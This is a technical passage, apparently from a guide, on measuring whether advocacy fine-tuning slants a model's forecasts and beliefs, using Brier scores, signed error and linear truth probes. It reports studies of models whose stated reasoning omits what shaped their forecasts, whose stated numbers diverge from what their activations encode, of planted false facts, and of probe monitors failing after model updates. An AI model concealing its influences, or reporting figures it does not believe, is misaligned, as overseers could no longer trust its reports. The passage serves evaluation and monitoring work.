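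Every model needs to read the same background material, because the material can slant its forecasts. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 111 prediction markets on the war in Ukraine. People bet on events in these markets, so a price can serve as a probability. On the 65 markets about control of territory, models that saw only a market summary and prices gave Russian captures a probability that was on average 2.0 percentage points higher than the market's. Adding English-language news, maps, charts and traders' comments raised the gap to 3.4 points, while adding Ukrainian military sources reduced it.

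When the English material moved a forecast towards capture, the move was wrong 64 to 72% of the time, judged against the market. This may be partly an artefact, because nearly all of these markets ended in "no". Prices therefore probably tended to fall, and many upward moves would have been wrong whatever caused them. But a fourth model whose training data included the outcomes was wrong about as often after such moves, which suggests that the text was at least partly responsible.

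The news was mostly Western, but it slanted the forecasts towards Russian advances, perhaps because it so often described Russia as attacking. A ministry archive full of complaints about an aggressive neighbouring fleet might similarly raise the probability a model gives to that fleet's success. The tester should therefore measure which side the forecasts favour instead of assuming it from whose documents the model read.

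Each model should answer every question several times in fresh conversations. The tester then averages the probabilities and scores the average. All models need the same number of samples, because averaging lowers the squared error by the variance between samples. Confidence intervals again come from resampling whole questions.

### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

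where pᵢ is the forecast for question i and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25. If an event's true probability is r, the expected score for a forecast of p is r(1 − r) + (p − r)², which is lowest when p = r. A forecaster therefore does best, on average, by giving its honest probability. Scoring rules with this property are called proper.

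A single score can't show what kind of mistake a model makes. To find out, the tester groups questions on which the model gave the same probability. If group k contains n_k questions with a forecast of p_k, a share o_k of its events happened, and the overall share was ō, then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

calibration error = Σ (n_k / N)(p_k − o_k)²

resolution = Σ (n_k / N)(o_k − ō)²

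uncertainty = ō(1 − ō).

Calibration error is low if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is high if the model separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so it is the same for every model that answers the same questions. When forecasts take many different values, the tester sorts them into bins, and the split of the score into these three parts becomes approximate.

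In an invented example, 100 possible outcomes would favour the ministry, and 40 of them happen. The original model assigns a probability of 0.7 to 40 of the outcomes, of which 28 happen, and 0.2 to the other 60, of which 12 happen. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 − 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.18. The advocate sorts the outcomes into the same two groups but assigns them probabilities of 0.85 and 0.35, so its score rises to 0.2025. The table also includes two other models.

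| Model | Forecasts | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | Average forecast minus share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 for 40 questions, 0.20 for 60 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Advocate | 0.85 for 40, 0.35 for 60 | 0.2025 | 0.0225 | 0.06 | +0.15 |
| Overconfident | 0.85 for 40, 0.10 for 60 | 0.195 | 0.015 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Less informed | 0.50 for 50 (25 happen), 0.30 for 50 (15 happen) | 0.23 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

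All of the advocate's rise of 0.0225 is calibration error. Its forecasts still rank events as well as the original's did, but they lean towards the ministry by 15 points. An official who knew this could subtract 15 points from each forecast and recover the original's numbers, as long as the lean stayed the same. The less informed model's forecasts are perfectly calibrated and favour neither side, but no such correction would improve them, because they are much worse at separating likely events from unlikely ones. This could happen if heavy training on speeches damaged the information about fishing stored in the model.

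Real forecasts can be close to the last row. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) scored six Claude and Qwen models, all since superseded, on 3,000 resolved market questions without giving them any news. They split the scores of one Claude Opus model into components, which for later events gave 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193. The model was fairly well calibrated, but its resolution was low. All four Claude models beat a constant forecast equal to the overall share of events that happened, but only by 0.024 to 0.033, and the smallest Qwen model did worse than the constant. The ministry should report this constant forecast beside its own models' scores.

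A drift study should compare Brier scores only on the same set of questions. As Paleka and colleagues point out, always giving the correct base rate b gets an expected score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for events with a 50% chance but only 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. A model fine-tuned for advocacy could therefore seem to improve just because its test contained a larger share of rare events.

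Many studies also report the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between forecasts and results across bins:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) |p_k − o_k|.

In the table, ECE is 0.15 for the advocate, 0.12 for the overconfident model, and zero for the other two. ECE ignores resolution and the direction of errors. Paleka and colleagues show why resolution matters with an example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated, while one who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the winner, is less well calibrated but much more useful.

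### Signed error for each side

To find out whether a model's mistakes favour one side, the tester keeps their sign. The signed error for the ministry, E_M, is the average forecast minus the share of events that happened, using only outcomes that favour the ministry. E_N is the same for outcomes that favour the neighbour. Then

lean towards the ministry = ½ (E_M − E_N)

general overprediction = ½ (E_M + E_N).

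The advocate's E_M is +0.15. Suppose 40 of the 100 matched outcomes favouring the neighbour also happen, and the advocate's average forecast for them is 0.30. Its E_N is then −0.10, which gives a lean of 0.125 and overprediction of 0.025. If E_N had been +0.15 instead, the lean would have been zero, because the model would have overpredicted both sets of outcomes equally.

A small lean is much easier to detect with signed error than with the Brier score. A uniform lean of b, added to calibrated forecasts, raises the Brier score by b², so a lean of 5 points adds only 0.0025. Even in the invented case, with a lean of 15 points on 100 questions, the 95% interval for the rise in the Brier score runs from about −0.002 to 0.047, which includes zero, while the interval for the signed error E_M runs from 0.07 to 0.23. The tester would need about 250 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the rise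 in the Brier score. In Khandoga and colleagues' study, squared bias similarly made up only 2 to 9% of the total error.

Another advantage of comparing two models on signed error is that the outcomes cancel out, because (p_advocate − o) − (p_original − o) is the difference between the forecasts. As soon as both models have answered, the ministry can therefore measure how far its model's forecasts have drifted. It needs the outcomes only to judge whether training introduced a lean or corrected one.

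That judgement can be badly wrong if many outcomes depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues cite forecasts about American politics made before the 2024 presidential election. A forecaster who assumed that one candidate would win had a good chance of beating one who weighed both possibilities. In the ministry's case, the tribunal's ruling could decide dozens of questions about quotas, licences and landings. If the ministry wins, an advocate that always expected victory will look like the best forecaster. The tester should limit the number of questions that depend on the ruling and resample them as one group.

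A set of questions can also contain too few surprises. Only three of the 65 territorial markets in the Ukraine study ended in "yes", so Khandoga and colleagues used market prices as their main reference, although those prices overstated Russian captures by 3.5 points. Small sets are also risky. Two versions of Claude Opus scored 0.102 and 0.229 on Li and colleagues' 34 later geopolitics questions, but differed by only 0.009 across all 1,501 questions. A few related events could produce the larger gap. The ministry will probably have to write several hundred questions of its own, on topics such as monthly landings, fish prices and votes in fisheries bodies.

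### Published tests of wishful and national bias

The test that seems closest to measuring wishful thinking turns out to measure something else. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 16 models 60 short scenarios, such as a person taking an exam, and asked separately for the probability of success and of failure. They calculated

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)),

with probabilities in percent, and called a positive result optimistic. Fourteen models had positive skews, from 4.2 to 16.6 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had negative ones.

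However, the formula simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which stays the same if success and failure are swapped. An optimistic model that answers 80% and 30% has a skew of 10, as does a pessimistic one that answers 30% and 80%. Skew therefore measures how much a model overrates whichever outcome the question names, much like the yes-bias found by comparing a claim with its negation. Cho and Koshiyama also report how far each of the two averages is from 50%, but this shows optimism only if success and failure are about equally likely in the scenarios, which can't be checked because the scenarios have no outcomes. The ministry can avoid this problem by using real events and scoring both sides.

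Their comparison of 11 models before and after chat training is more useful. The skew fell in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and rose in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. Since the skew can move in either direction after chat training, the placebo should answer the forecast questions too.

Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, compared four models with a record of real decisions. The models voted as each permanent member of the UN Security Council on 66 draft resolutions that had failed. A model scored +1 if it voted in favour where the country had voted against, −1 for the reverse, and +0.5 or −0.5 for errors involving abstentions. The Western members were more supportive in the simulated votes than in the real ones. The models may have read about these past votes, but the ministry could apply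 the same scoring to votes that a fisheries commission has yet to hold.

A one-sided error can have causes other than favouritism. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) reports that many models put Kamala Harris's favourability in 2024 at 60 to 80% or more when polls were nearly even. Their errors about Donald Trump were smaller and changed direction depending on the poll. The paper suggests that the models may have had different amounts of information about the two candidates. The ministry's advocate will have been trained on far more text about the ministry's fleet than about the neighbour's, so its errors could be one-sided for the same reason.

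A lean may also depend on the opponent. *It's the humans, not the data* measured favourability instead of forecasts, and found that one Qwen model favoured China by 4.34 over the United States but by only 0.78 over Indonesia. Adding questions about disputes with a third state would help test whether the advocate favours its own ministry in general or only against this neighbour. None of these studies compared a model's forecasts before and after advocacy training.

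### Forecasters that state more confidence than they should

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared what forecasting models state with what their activations contain. It mainly studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a Qwen model that the company Eternis trained to forecast. The model answered open questions, such as where a court hearing would take place, and gave its confidence in each answer. Its average confidence was about 50%, but only 37% of its answers were correct. When it stated 75% confidence, it was right 44% of the time.

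The researchers then trained probes on the model's activations to predict whether its answer was correct. The best probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. The difference was larger in two Zhipu models that had no special forecasting training. In GLM-4.7-Flash, the ECE was 0.054 for the probe and 0.287 for stated confidence. In GLM-4.5-Air, it was 0.102 for the probe and 0.255 for stated confidence.

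In the Eternis model, the probe was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The stated numbers therefore contained much of the same information on a distorted scale. These probes were trained on thousands of settled forecasts to estimate whether a model's own answer is correct. They do not show whether the model treats a particular claim about cod as true.

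Sarfati and colleagues also tested how much the forecasts depended on written reasoning. They made the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B answer immediately, with its reasoning left blank. On the main test set, 67% of these answers matched the one it usually gave after reasoning, and its confidence was nearly the same either way. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points and corrected 4% of the questions that the model got wrong when it answered immediately. If the ministry's model behaves similarly, asking it to reason more about next year's landings will usually lengthen its argument without changing the forecast.

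That argument may also leave out what influenced the forecast. The researchers removed news articles one at a time from the 8B model's prompts, which gave 1,303 comparisons. In 460 of them the stated probability moved by more than 5 points, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would between repeated runs. Some of these movements may be due to chance, since each probability averaged only three samples. But the probe's readings usually moved in the same direction as the forecast even when the reasoning did not change.

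The model more often disclosed its use of false evidence that the researchers added. It adopted and mentioned a fabricated article in 81.2% of 489 questions, and adopted one without mentioning it in only 2.5%. Because of this difference, reading the advocate's reasoning is a poor way for the ministry to look for partisan influence. A better test would be to remove the ministry's press releases from the prompt and ask again.

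### Why rewarding correct answers can harm calibration

Some overconfidence comes from ordinary training. Developers often train models on mathematics and factual questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p, whatever confidence the model states. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting uncertainty adds nothing to the reward.

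Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small Qwen model this way on factual questions that require several steps. Its accuracy on them rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. On six other sets of questions, however, accuracy hardly changed and ECE worsened from 0.40 to 0.46. The researchers then subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward. If the model states confidence q, its expected reward becomes

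p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The reward is now highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be correct and states the true probability that it is correct. With this reward, accuracy was 62.1% on the training task, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell to 0.03 on that task and 0.21 on the other sets.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that correctness-only training on mathematics raised a model's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and made it more overconfident. Ma and colleagues also show that when a model is overconfident, the changes that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. In their experiments, a single reward for both accuracy and calibration reduced accuracy, while rewarding the reasoning and the stated confidence separately kept accuracy high and improved calibration. These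 findings are compatible with Damani and colleagues' result, which concerns the best possible model, not how training gets there.

The ministry's rewards may be worse for calibration than either of these, because they depend on whether raters are persuaded. Raters will probably find "the tribunal will rule for us" more convincing than "there is a 60% chance". The advocate could become overconfident about everything, as in the third row of the table, without leaning towards the ministry. Further training might repair this. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes training reasoning models on factual questions to state the confidence that a calibrated probe reads from their activations. The ministry should score the advocate's forecasts before and after any such repair.

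### A forecast is also a report

Advocacy training can slant a model's forecasts like any of its other answers, even though forecasts can be checked against outcomes. No press officer will have written that the neighbour has a 35% chance of exceeding its March quota, so the advocate can't repeat a memorised line. But it may have learned a general habit of favouring the ministry and, for example, add 15 points to the probability of every outcome that suits the ministry.

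The advocate in the invented case could be shifting its reported forecasts without having changed its beliefs. Its resolution is unchanged, so it can still tell likely events from unlikely ones, which may suggest a shift in reporting. But a model that had really come to expect better outcomes for the ministry would give the same forecasts and get the same scores.

One partial check is to tell every model that an independent body will score its forecasts with the Brier rule. If the advocate's lean then shrinks much more than the placebo's, at least part of that lean was probably in what the model reported rather than in what it believed. A lean that remains is harder to interpret, because telling a model the scoring rule doesn't guarantee calibrated forecasts. The standard prompts in the dataset that Sarfati and colleagues used explained a reward based on the Brier score, but Eternis-Forecaster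 was still overconfident.

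## Building a truth probe and comparing its scores

A truth probe scores a statement using only the activations the model computes while reading it, so it can help show whether a lean in the advocate's forecasts comes from what the model treats as true.

Probing requires access to the model's weights, or at least to a computer that runs them and saves the activations. A ministry that fine-tunes an open model such as Llama or Qwen has this access. A ministry that buys a closed model, or fine-tunes one through the company's online service, usually gets back only text and perhaps some token probabilities, so it can't run a probe itself. It could ask the company to run one and disclose the statements used.

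### The basic method

The tester starts with several hundred statements, half clearly true and half clearly false, on subjects unrelated to the dispute. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Germany" make a good pair because they differ only in the word that makes the second one false. The statements should not mention cod, trawlers or the two states, since advocacy training may have changed how the model represents them.

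The model reads each statement, and the tester saves its activations at one layer and one token. This gives a list h of several thousand numbers per statement. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b,

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant that sets the cutoff between "false" and "true" at zero. There are two common ways to choose w. A difference-of-means probe subtracts the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones:

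w = mean(h, true statements) − mean(h, false statements).

A logistic probe instead uses the w and b that minimise

−Σ [y log σ(score) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(score))],

where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns a score into a probability. The logistic probe often separates its training statements better. But with thousands of weights and only hundreds of statements, it can fit accidental differences between them, so testers usually add a penalty for large weights. The recipe that Sturgeon and colleagues used is a reasonable starting point. They took 800 true and 800 false statements, put every activation on a common scale, and fitted a logistic probe with a strong penalty.

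Next, the tester checks the probe on subjects it was not trained on. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks statements backwards. If the probe passes, the tester uses it to score the disputed claims in the original, placebo, advocate and opposite-side models. The tester can apply the original model's probe to every copy (a frozen probe) or fit a new one on each (a refitted probe), though doing both is safest.

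In 2022 and 2023, several groups found that simple classifiers could separate true from false statements using a model's activations, in one case without any labelled examples. Another group made models more truthful by shifting their activations in the direction of "true", which suggests that models use this information when they answer. Later work has mostly found limits. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reviews studies in which probes failed on negated sentences, on new kinds of task, or when extra text came before the statement. As a result, testers now use more varied statements and check more layers.

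### Choosing the statements

A probe that is accurate on one dataset may not detect truth in general. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a logistic probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The probe correctly classified 82% of new answers from TruthfulQA, but only 54% of answers from eight other datasets, where guessing would get 50%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct got 63% on those eight datasets.

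Training the probe on more than 40 datasets raised its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to about 70%. Adding datasets helped much more than adding examples to each one, and even about ten examples per dataset worked well. The ministry should therefore prefer 40 statements on each of 20 subjects to 800 statements about capital cities.

The statements should also vary in difficulty. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements that a model could check by comparing two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." The probe's AUROC was only 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, which require counting. A probe trained on the harder statements reached 0.82, so the activations contained the information, but not in a form the first probe could use.

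This is a problem for the ministry, because judging whether trawlers caused most of the fall in the cod stock requires weighing fishing against warmer water, while a model can simply recall the location of Marseille. The test set should therefore include settled claims about main causes, such as "Smoking causes most cases of lung cancer", with false counterparts that name a lesser cause. If the probe can't rank the true claims above the false ones, its score for the trawler claim is very weak evidence of what the model believes.

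### Layer, token, template and negation

A probe whose layer was chosen by accuracy on plain statements can fail badly on negated ones. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 layers, Poulis and colleagues' probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." Between layers 4 and 10, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated sentences, so they scored true sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. They had probably learned to detect whether the city and the country belong together, which gives the right answer only when the sentence isn't negated. From the middle layers onwards, the probes handled both kinds of sentence.

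The remedy is to include negated statements in both the probe's training and test sets, then compare all layers. Negating the disputed claim is also a useful check. If "The trawlers caused most of the fall" and "The trawlers did not cause most of the fall" both score higher after fine-tuning, the probe is probably responding to the subject rather than to the truth of the claim.

Probe performance can differ a lot between nearby layers. In Sturgeon and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the average AUROC on datasets left out of training was 0.71 at layer 26, 0.85 at layer 30 and 0.70 at layer 32. The tester should choose a layer using the original model and the undisputed statements, before scoring any claim about cod. The tester should also report results from neighbouring layers, because a result that appears at only one layer is weak evidence.

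The choice of token is simpler. Most testers use the final one, because each token's activations can reflect only the text up to that point. At "trawlers", for example, the model has not yet read what the trawlers are supposed to have done. Every statement should end with the same punctuation mark, or the probe may pick up differences between endings. A poor choice of token usually leads to an AUROC near 0.5, or to scores that change when the tester deletes the full stop.

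A probe that works on plain text can fail on text inside the chat template, the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted their probes on plain text and then tested them on statements inside the template. The layer 30 probe, which had done very well on plain text, did no better than chance, while the layer 56 probe still worked, with an AUROC of 0.92. A ministry that checked its probe only on plain text could therefore choose a layer that fails on the chat format its officials use.

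Instructions have a similar effect. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the probes for simple facts had weights almost unrelated to those of probes fitted without the question. Fitting and applying the probe in the same format is safer, as Slocum and colleagues did. They trained theirs on 200 true and false quiz items in chat format, using the final token at layer 35 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

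They also found that a persuasive system prompt alone often made the probe score a false claim as true and the correct one as false, although a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. If the advocate's usual system prompt describes the ministry's case, the tester must remove it before probing, or the probe will measure the prompt's effect as well as the training's.

### Calculating calibrated lift

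Raw probe scores from two models are not directly comparable. Fine-tuning can raise the scores of all statements, or bring true and false statements closer together, without affecting the trawler claim in particular. Sturgeon and colleagues deal with this by measuring each claim against undisputed statements in the same model:

calibrated score = (claim's score − average false score) / (average true score − average false score)

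calibrated lift = calibrated score after training − calibrated score before training.

On this scale the average false statement is at 0 and the average true one at 1. Suppose the ministry's probe gives these invented scores:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average false statement | −2 | −1.5 |
| Average true statement | 3 | 2.5 |
| Trawler claim | −1 | 0.1 |
| Calibrated score of the claim | 0.20 | 0.40 |

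The calibrated lift is 0.20, so the claim's score has risen by a fifth of the gap between the average false statement and the average true one. This does not mean the model now considers the claim 20 percentage points more probable.

The claim's raw score rose by 1.1, but 0.3 of that is not specific to the claim. The gap between true and false statements shrank from 5 to 4, and a claim that kept its calibrated score of 0.20 would have risen from −1 to −0.7. The claim is still closer to the average false statement than to the average true one, but its raw score crossed zero, so a tester who looked only at the probe's classification would report that the claim had changed from false to true.

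As with stated answers, the placebo shows how much of the lift comes from training in general. If the claim's calibrated score in the placebo is 0.25, the placebo's lift is 0.05 and the advocate's net lift is 0.15.

The average true and false scores should come from statements that the probe was not fitted on, because a logistic probe separates its own training statements too widely. The gap between the two averages should also be fairly large, because with a gap of only 0.5, a trivial change of 0.1 in a raw score becomes a lift of 0.20. Scores from single sentences are noisy, so the tester should write the trawler claim in 20 or more ways and average the results. Sturgeon and colleagues used 120 statements of each kind for every historical figure.

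### Comparing a claim with its rival

The tester can also measure whether the ministry's account has overtaken its rival. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, did this for 12 facts from recent news, using the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6-27B. They trained copies of the model on false versions of the facts, one fact per copy, and calculated

margin = (average score of true statements about the fact − average score of the false versions) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts.

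A large margin means the model still represents the original fact as true, while a margin near or below zero means the false version has replaced it.

All the trained models stated the false version in their answers, but their margins differed. The researchers produced one set of training answers by telling a model to assert the false fact, and another by describing a world in which the fact was true. They removed these instructions before training. Training on the first set often left the original fact ahead, while training on the second put the false version ahead in most cases. Among models trained on the first set, those with larger margins also gave more harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions, with a correlation of 0.96 on one group of questions and 0.77 on another. Training a model to say things it still represents as false may therefore have side effects, even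 if its beliefs about the fishery don't change.

For the ministry, the two rival claims could be "The neighbour's trawlers caused most of the fall" and "Warmer water caused most of the fall". If training on so much text about cod raised both scores equally, the margin would not change. But the margin could change either because the score for the trawler claim rose or because the score for the warmer-water claim fell, so it is best to report the calibrated lift of each claim alongside the margin.

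Slocum and colleagues tried a stricter test for any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and real facts. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and added 20 unplanted facts to the test set. They trained probes on 59 of these 60 facts, with labels marking which planted facts were false, and tested the probes on the remaining one.

The probes detected most of the planted falsehoods, but none of the ones about events after the model's original training data ended, and only two of the five about slightly earlier events. These were the most plausible falsehoods, and the ministry's claim about trawlers is plausible too, so a probe may miss it. Even if a probe finds a difference, the model may still believe the claim. One probe responded partly to how hypothetical or unusual a text seemed, and the synthetic training documents contained more words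 expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

### Following a change during training

Measurements at several points during training can show when a change happens. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tracked models' preferred answers in this way, though they did not train a truth probe. They continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, for 12,000 steps. The text covered 52 simple facts, such as that the cheetah is the fastest animal, rewritten as news, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and other formats. In a chosen share of the texts, they replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one ("tiger").

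| Share of texts with the wrong answer | Share of responses with the wrong answer after training |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, and up to about 64% |

Unclear responses mostly stayed between 25 and 35%, so the models were replacing right answers with wrong ones more than they were becoming unsure. A model would usually prefer the right answer for a long stretch of training and then switch quickly. When all the texts were wrong, a visible shift began after about 1,000 steps. The ministry should therefore save its model often during training, since the model might learn to argue well enough before its answers shift.

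The 10% row is less reassuring than it looks because the other 90% of the texts repeated the right answer. A ministry's archive rarely includes texts that argue the neighbour's case, so its mix of texts on the trawler claim is probably closer to the last row.

Churina and colleagues also used a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which answer ranks highest there. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the switch to wrong answers occurred mainly in layers 25 to 36, the last third of the network. Replacing late activations with those of a model not exposed to the false texts restored the right answer in up to 56.8% of cases.

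They conclude that training overwrote the models' factual representations, but this may be too strong. Both methods measure which answer the model is about to give, and a model that had merely learned to say "tiger" could show the same late switch. Early in training, the models did write coherent justifications for their wrong answers, which suggests a deeper change than that, but these justifications later broke down into repetition. When the models were asked in Russian, their answers were more often unclear and less consistently wrong. A truth probe would have been useful here.

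A smaller experiment on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did use a truth probe. The researcher trained each copy of a model on 40,000 to 80,000 synthetic documents to plant one of three plainly false claims. A difference-of-means probe at the middle layer, trained on true and false translations between Spanish and English, estimated the probability that various statements were true. In the 8B model, the probe was 93.5% accurate on average when tested on other subjects. The related claims in the table are those that the planted claim makes more likely, such as new school science curricula after the discovery of a dwarf planet.

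| Planted fact | Planted claim, 3B model | Planted claim, 8B model | Related claims, 3B model | Related claims, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.47 → 0.45 |
| A dwarf planet discovered in 2024 | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.68 → 0.62 |
| Mathematics that varies by location | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.44 → 0.60 |

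The probe's scores for the planted claims rose in every case. In the 3B model, scores also rose for the related claims and for some control claims unrelated to the planted fact, such as whether sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins. In the 8B model, scores for the control claims mostly stayed the same, and scores for the related claims rose only for the fact about mathematics.

These probabilities are uncalibrated, and calibrating them changes the results. In the 8B model trained on the dwarf planet, the average for undisputed true statements fell from 0.90 to 0.76, while the average for false ones barely moved (0.02 to 0.03). The average for related claims fell less than the average for true statements, so their calibrated score rose from 0.75 to 0.81. For mathematics, the calibrated score of the related claims rose by 0.37, more than twice the raw rise of 0.16. This correction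 is rough, based on only 20 related claims and 40 undisputed statements per model. The control claims would need the same correction to show whether the change was specific to related subjects.

Training on each planted fact narrowed the gap between the probe's scores for true and false statements. In the 8B model, the gap fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, and refitting the probe did not remove the effect. Training on airline conversations or truthful assistant chats left the gap almost unchanged, but training on mathematics problems narrowed it to 0.75 without planting any false facts. A narrower gap in the ministry's advocate would therefore not prove that the speeches had damaged the model's ability to tell true statements from false ones, unless the placebo model had been trained on similar text without its gap narrowing.

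## When a probe score changes but the belief may not have

A calibrated lift of 0.20 on the trawler claim would worry the ministry, but a probe measures only activations, and training can change those for reasons that have little to do with what the model believes is true. Some changes produce a lift even though the model's belief in the claim hasn't changed. Others make a model that has come to believe the press line look as if it rejects it. The checks for these errors mostly use copies of the model that the ministry has already trained, plus a few dozen well-chosen statements.

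### Activations that move during training

A frozen probe measures activations along one fixed direction, but fine-tuning may turn the direction that separates true statements from false ones. Suppose the activations for true and false statements form round clouds of equal size, and the line between their centres turns by an angle θ away from the probe's direction. The probe then measures only a fraction cos θ of the distance between the centres, which is 87% at 30°, 50% at 60° and zero at 90°. A tester could conclude that the advocate no longer distinguishes truth from falsehood, when only the direction has changed.

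Quite large rotations can leave a probe's performance almost unchanged. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes for harmful requests (not truth probes) on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos then applied each probe, without refitting, to two successors of its base model, the developer's chat model and a distilled model made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 samples curated with a stronger reasoning model. Distillation rotated the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 30° to 35°, and chat training rotated it by 17° to 34°. The AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and larger rotations did not go with larger losses.

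The probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation available in the distilled models, more than the 82 to 86% that the cosine formula predicted. A probe's score changes only when activations move along w, so part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the score. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt began with "How", rotated by similar amounts. The ministry therefore learns little from the angle, and should instead test the frozen probe on the advocate's activations for undisputed statements.

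That test can still miss a change that raises every score together, because AUROC depends only on the ranking. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes for harmful prompts across 16 public model updates. They had set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In the worst case, the share flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although no AUROC in their main comparisons moved by more than 0.0058. If a truth probe's scores drifted upwards in the same way, the probe could switch the trawler claim from "false" to "true", along with many plain falsehoods.

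Calibrated lift guards against this. It also cancels a uniform shrinkage by cos θ, which scales the claim's score and both averages by the same factor. But correcting for position and spread is not always enough. Shire and Kim used the mean and standard deviation of the scores to predict the new share of flagged prompts. Their predictions were within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 comparisons, but in only 77.3% of the 22 where the share had changed.

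A claim's probe score may change partly because fine-tuning shifts the model's activations more for some subjects than for others. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that fine-tuning changed the activations for entities that were not in the training data by an average cosine distance of about 11%. These activations did not all shift in the same way, and the pattern suggested interference between similar entities. Activations for sentences about cod could likewise shift more than those for sentences about capital cities. Suppose the trawler claim's calibrated score rises from 0.20 to 0.40, while scores for undisputed statements about fishing, both true and false, rise by 0.12. Then only 0.08 of the claim's 0.20 increase is specific to that claim.

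A long training run or a high learning rate (the size of each weight update) might also move the trawler score through noise alone, which is another reason to give the placebo model the same training settings. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the excluded forms, but their internal representations of those forms changed only after orders of magnitude more steps. They attribute the late change to accumulated noise in the weight updates. Doubling the learning rate halved the time until behaviour changed, but cut the time until representations changed to about a quarter.

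### Choosing between frozen and refitted probes

Refitting a probe during training can prevent some of the accuracy loss seen with a frozen probe. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared frozen and refitted probes during reward-based training on coding. The probes tried to recover which of several tasks a prompt had assigned to a given name. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of probes refitted at each stage fell to 0.792, so refitting avoided about half of the loss. The other half may have occurred because the model lost some of the information or because the information became harder for a linear probe to read.

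Another remedy is to translate the trained model's activations back into the original model's terms. The tester runs both models on the same ordinary text and finds a matrix A and a constant vector c that bring A h + c as close as possible to the original's activations, where h is the trained model's. The frozen probe's score is then

score = w · (A h + c) + b.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A map fitted without labels restored them in all nine cases, while rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) similarly concludes that fine-tuning often makes frozen probes unreliable but usually preserves the information they measured.

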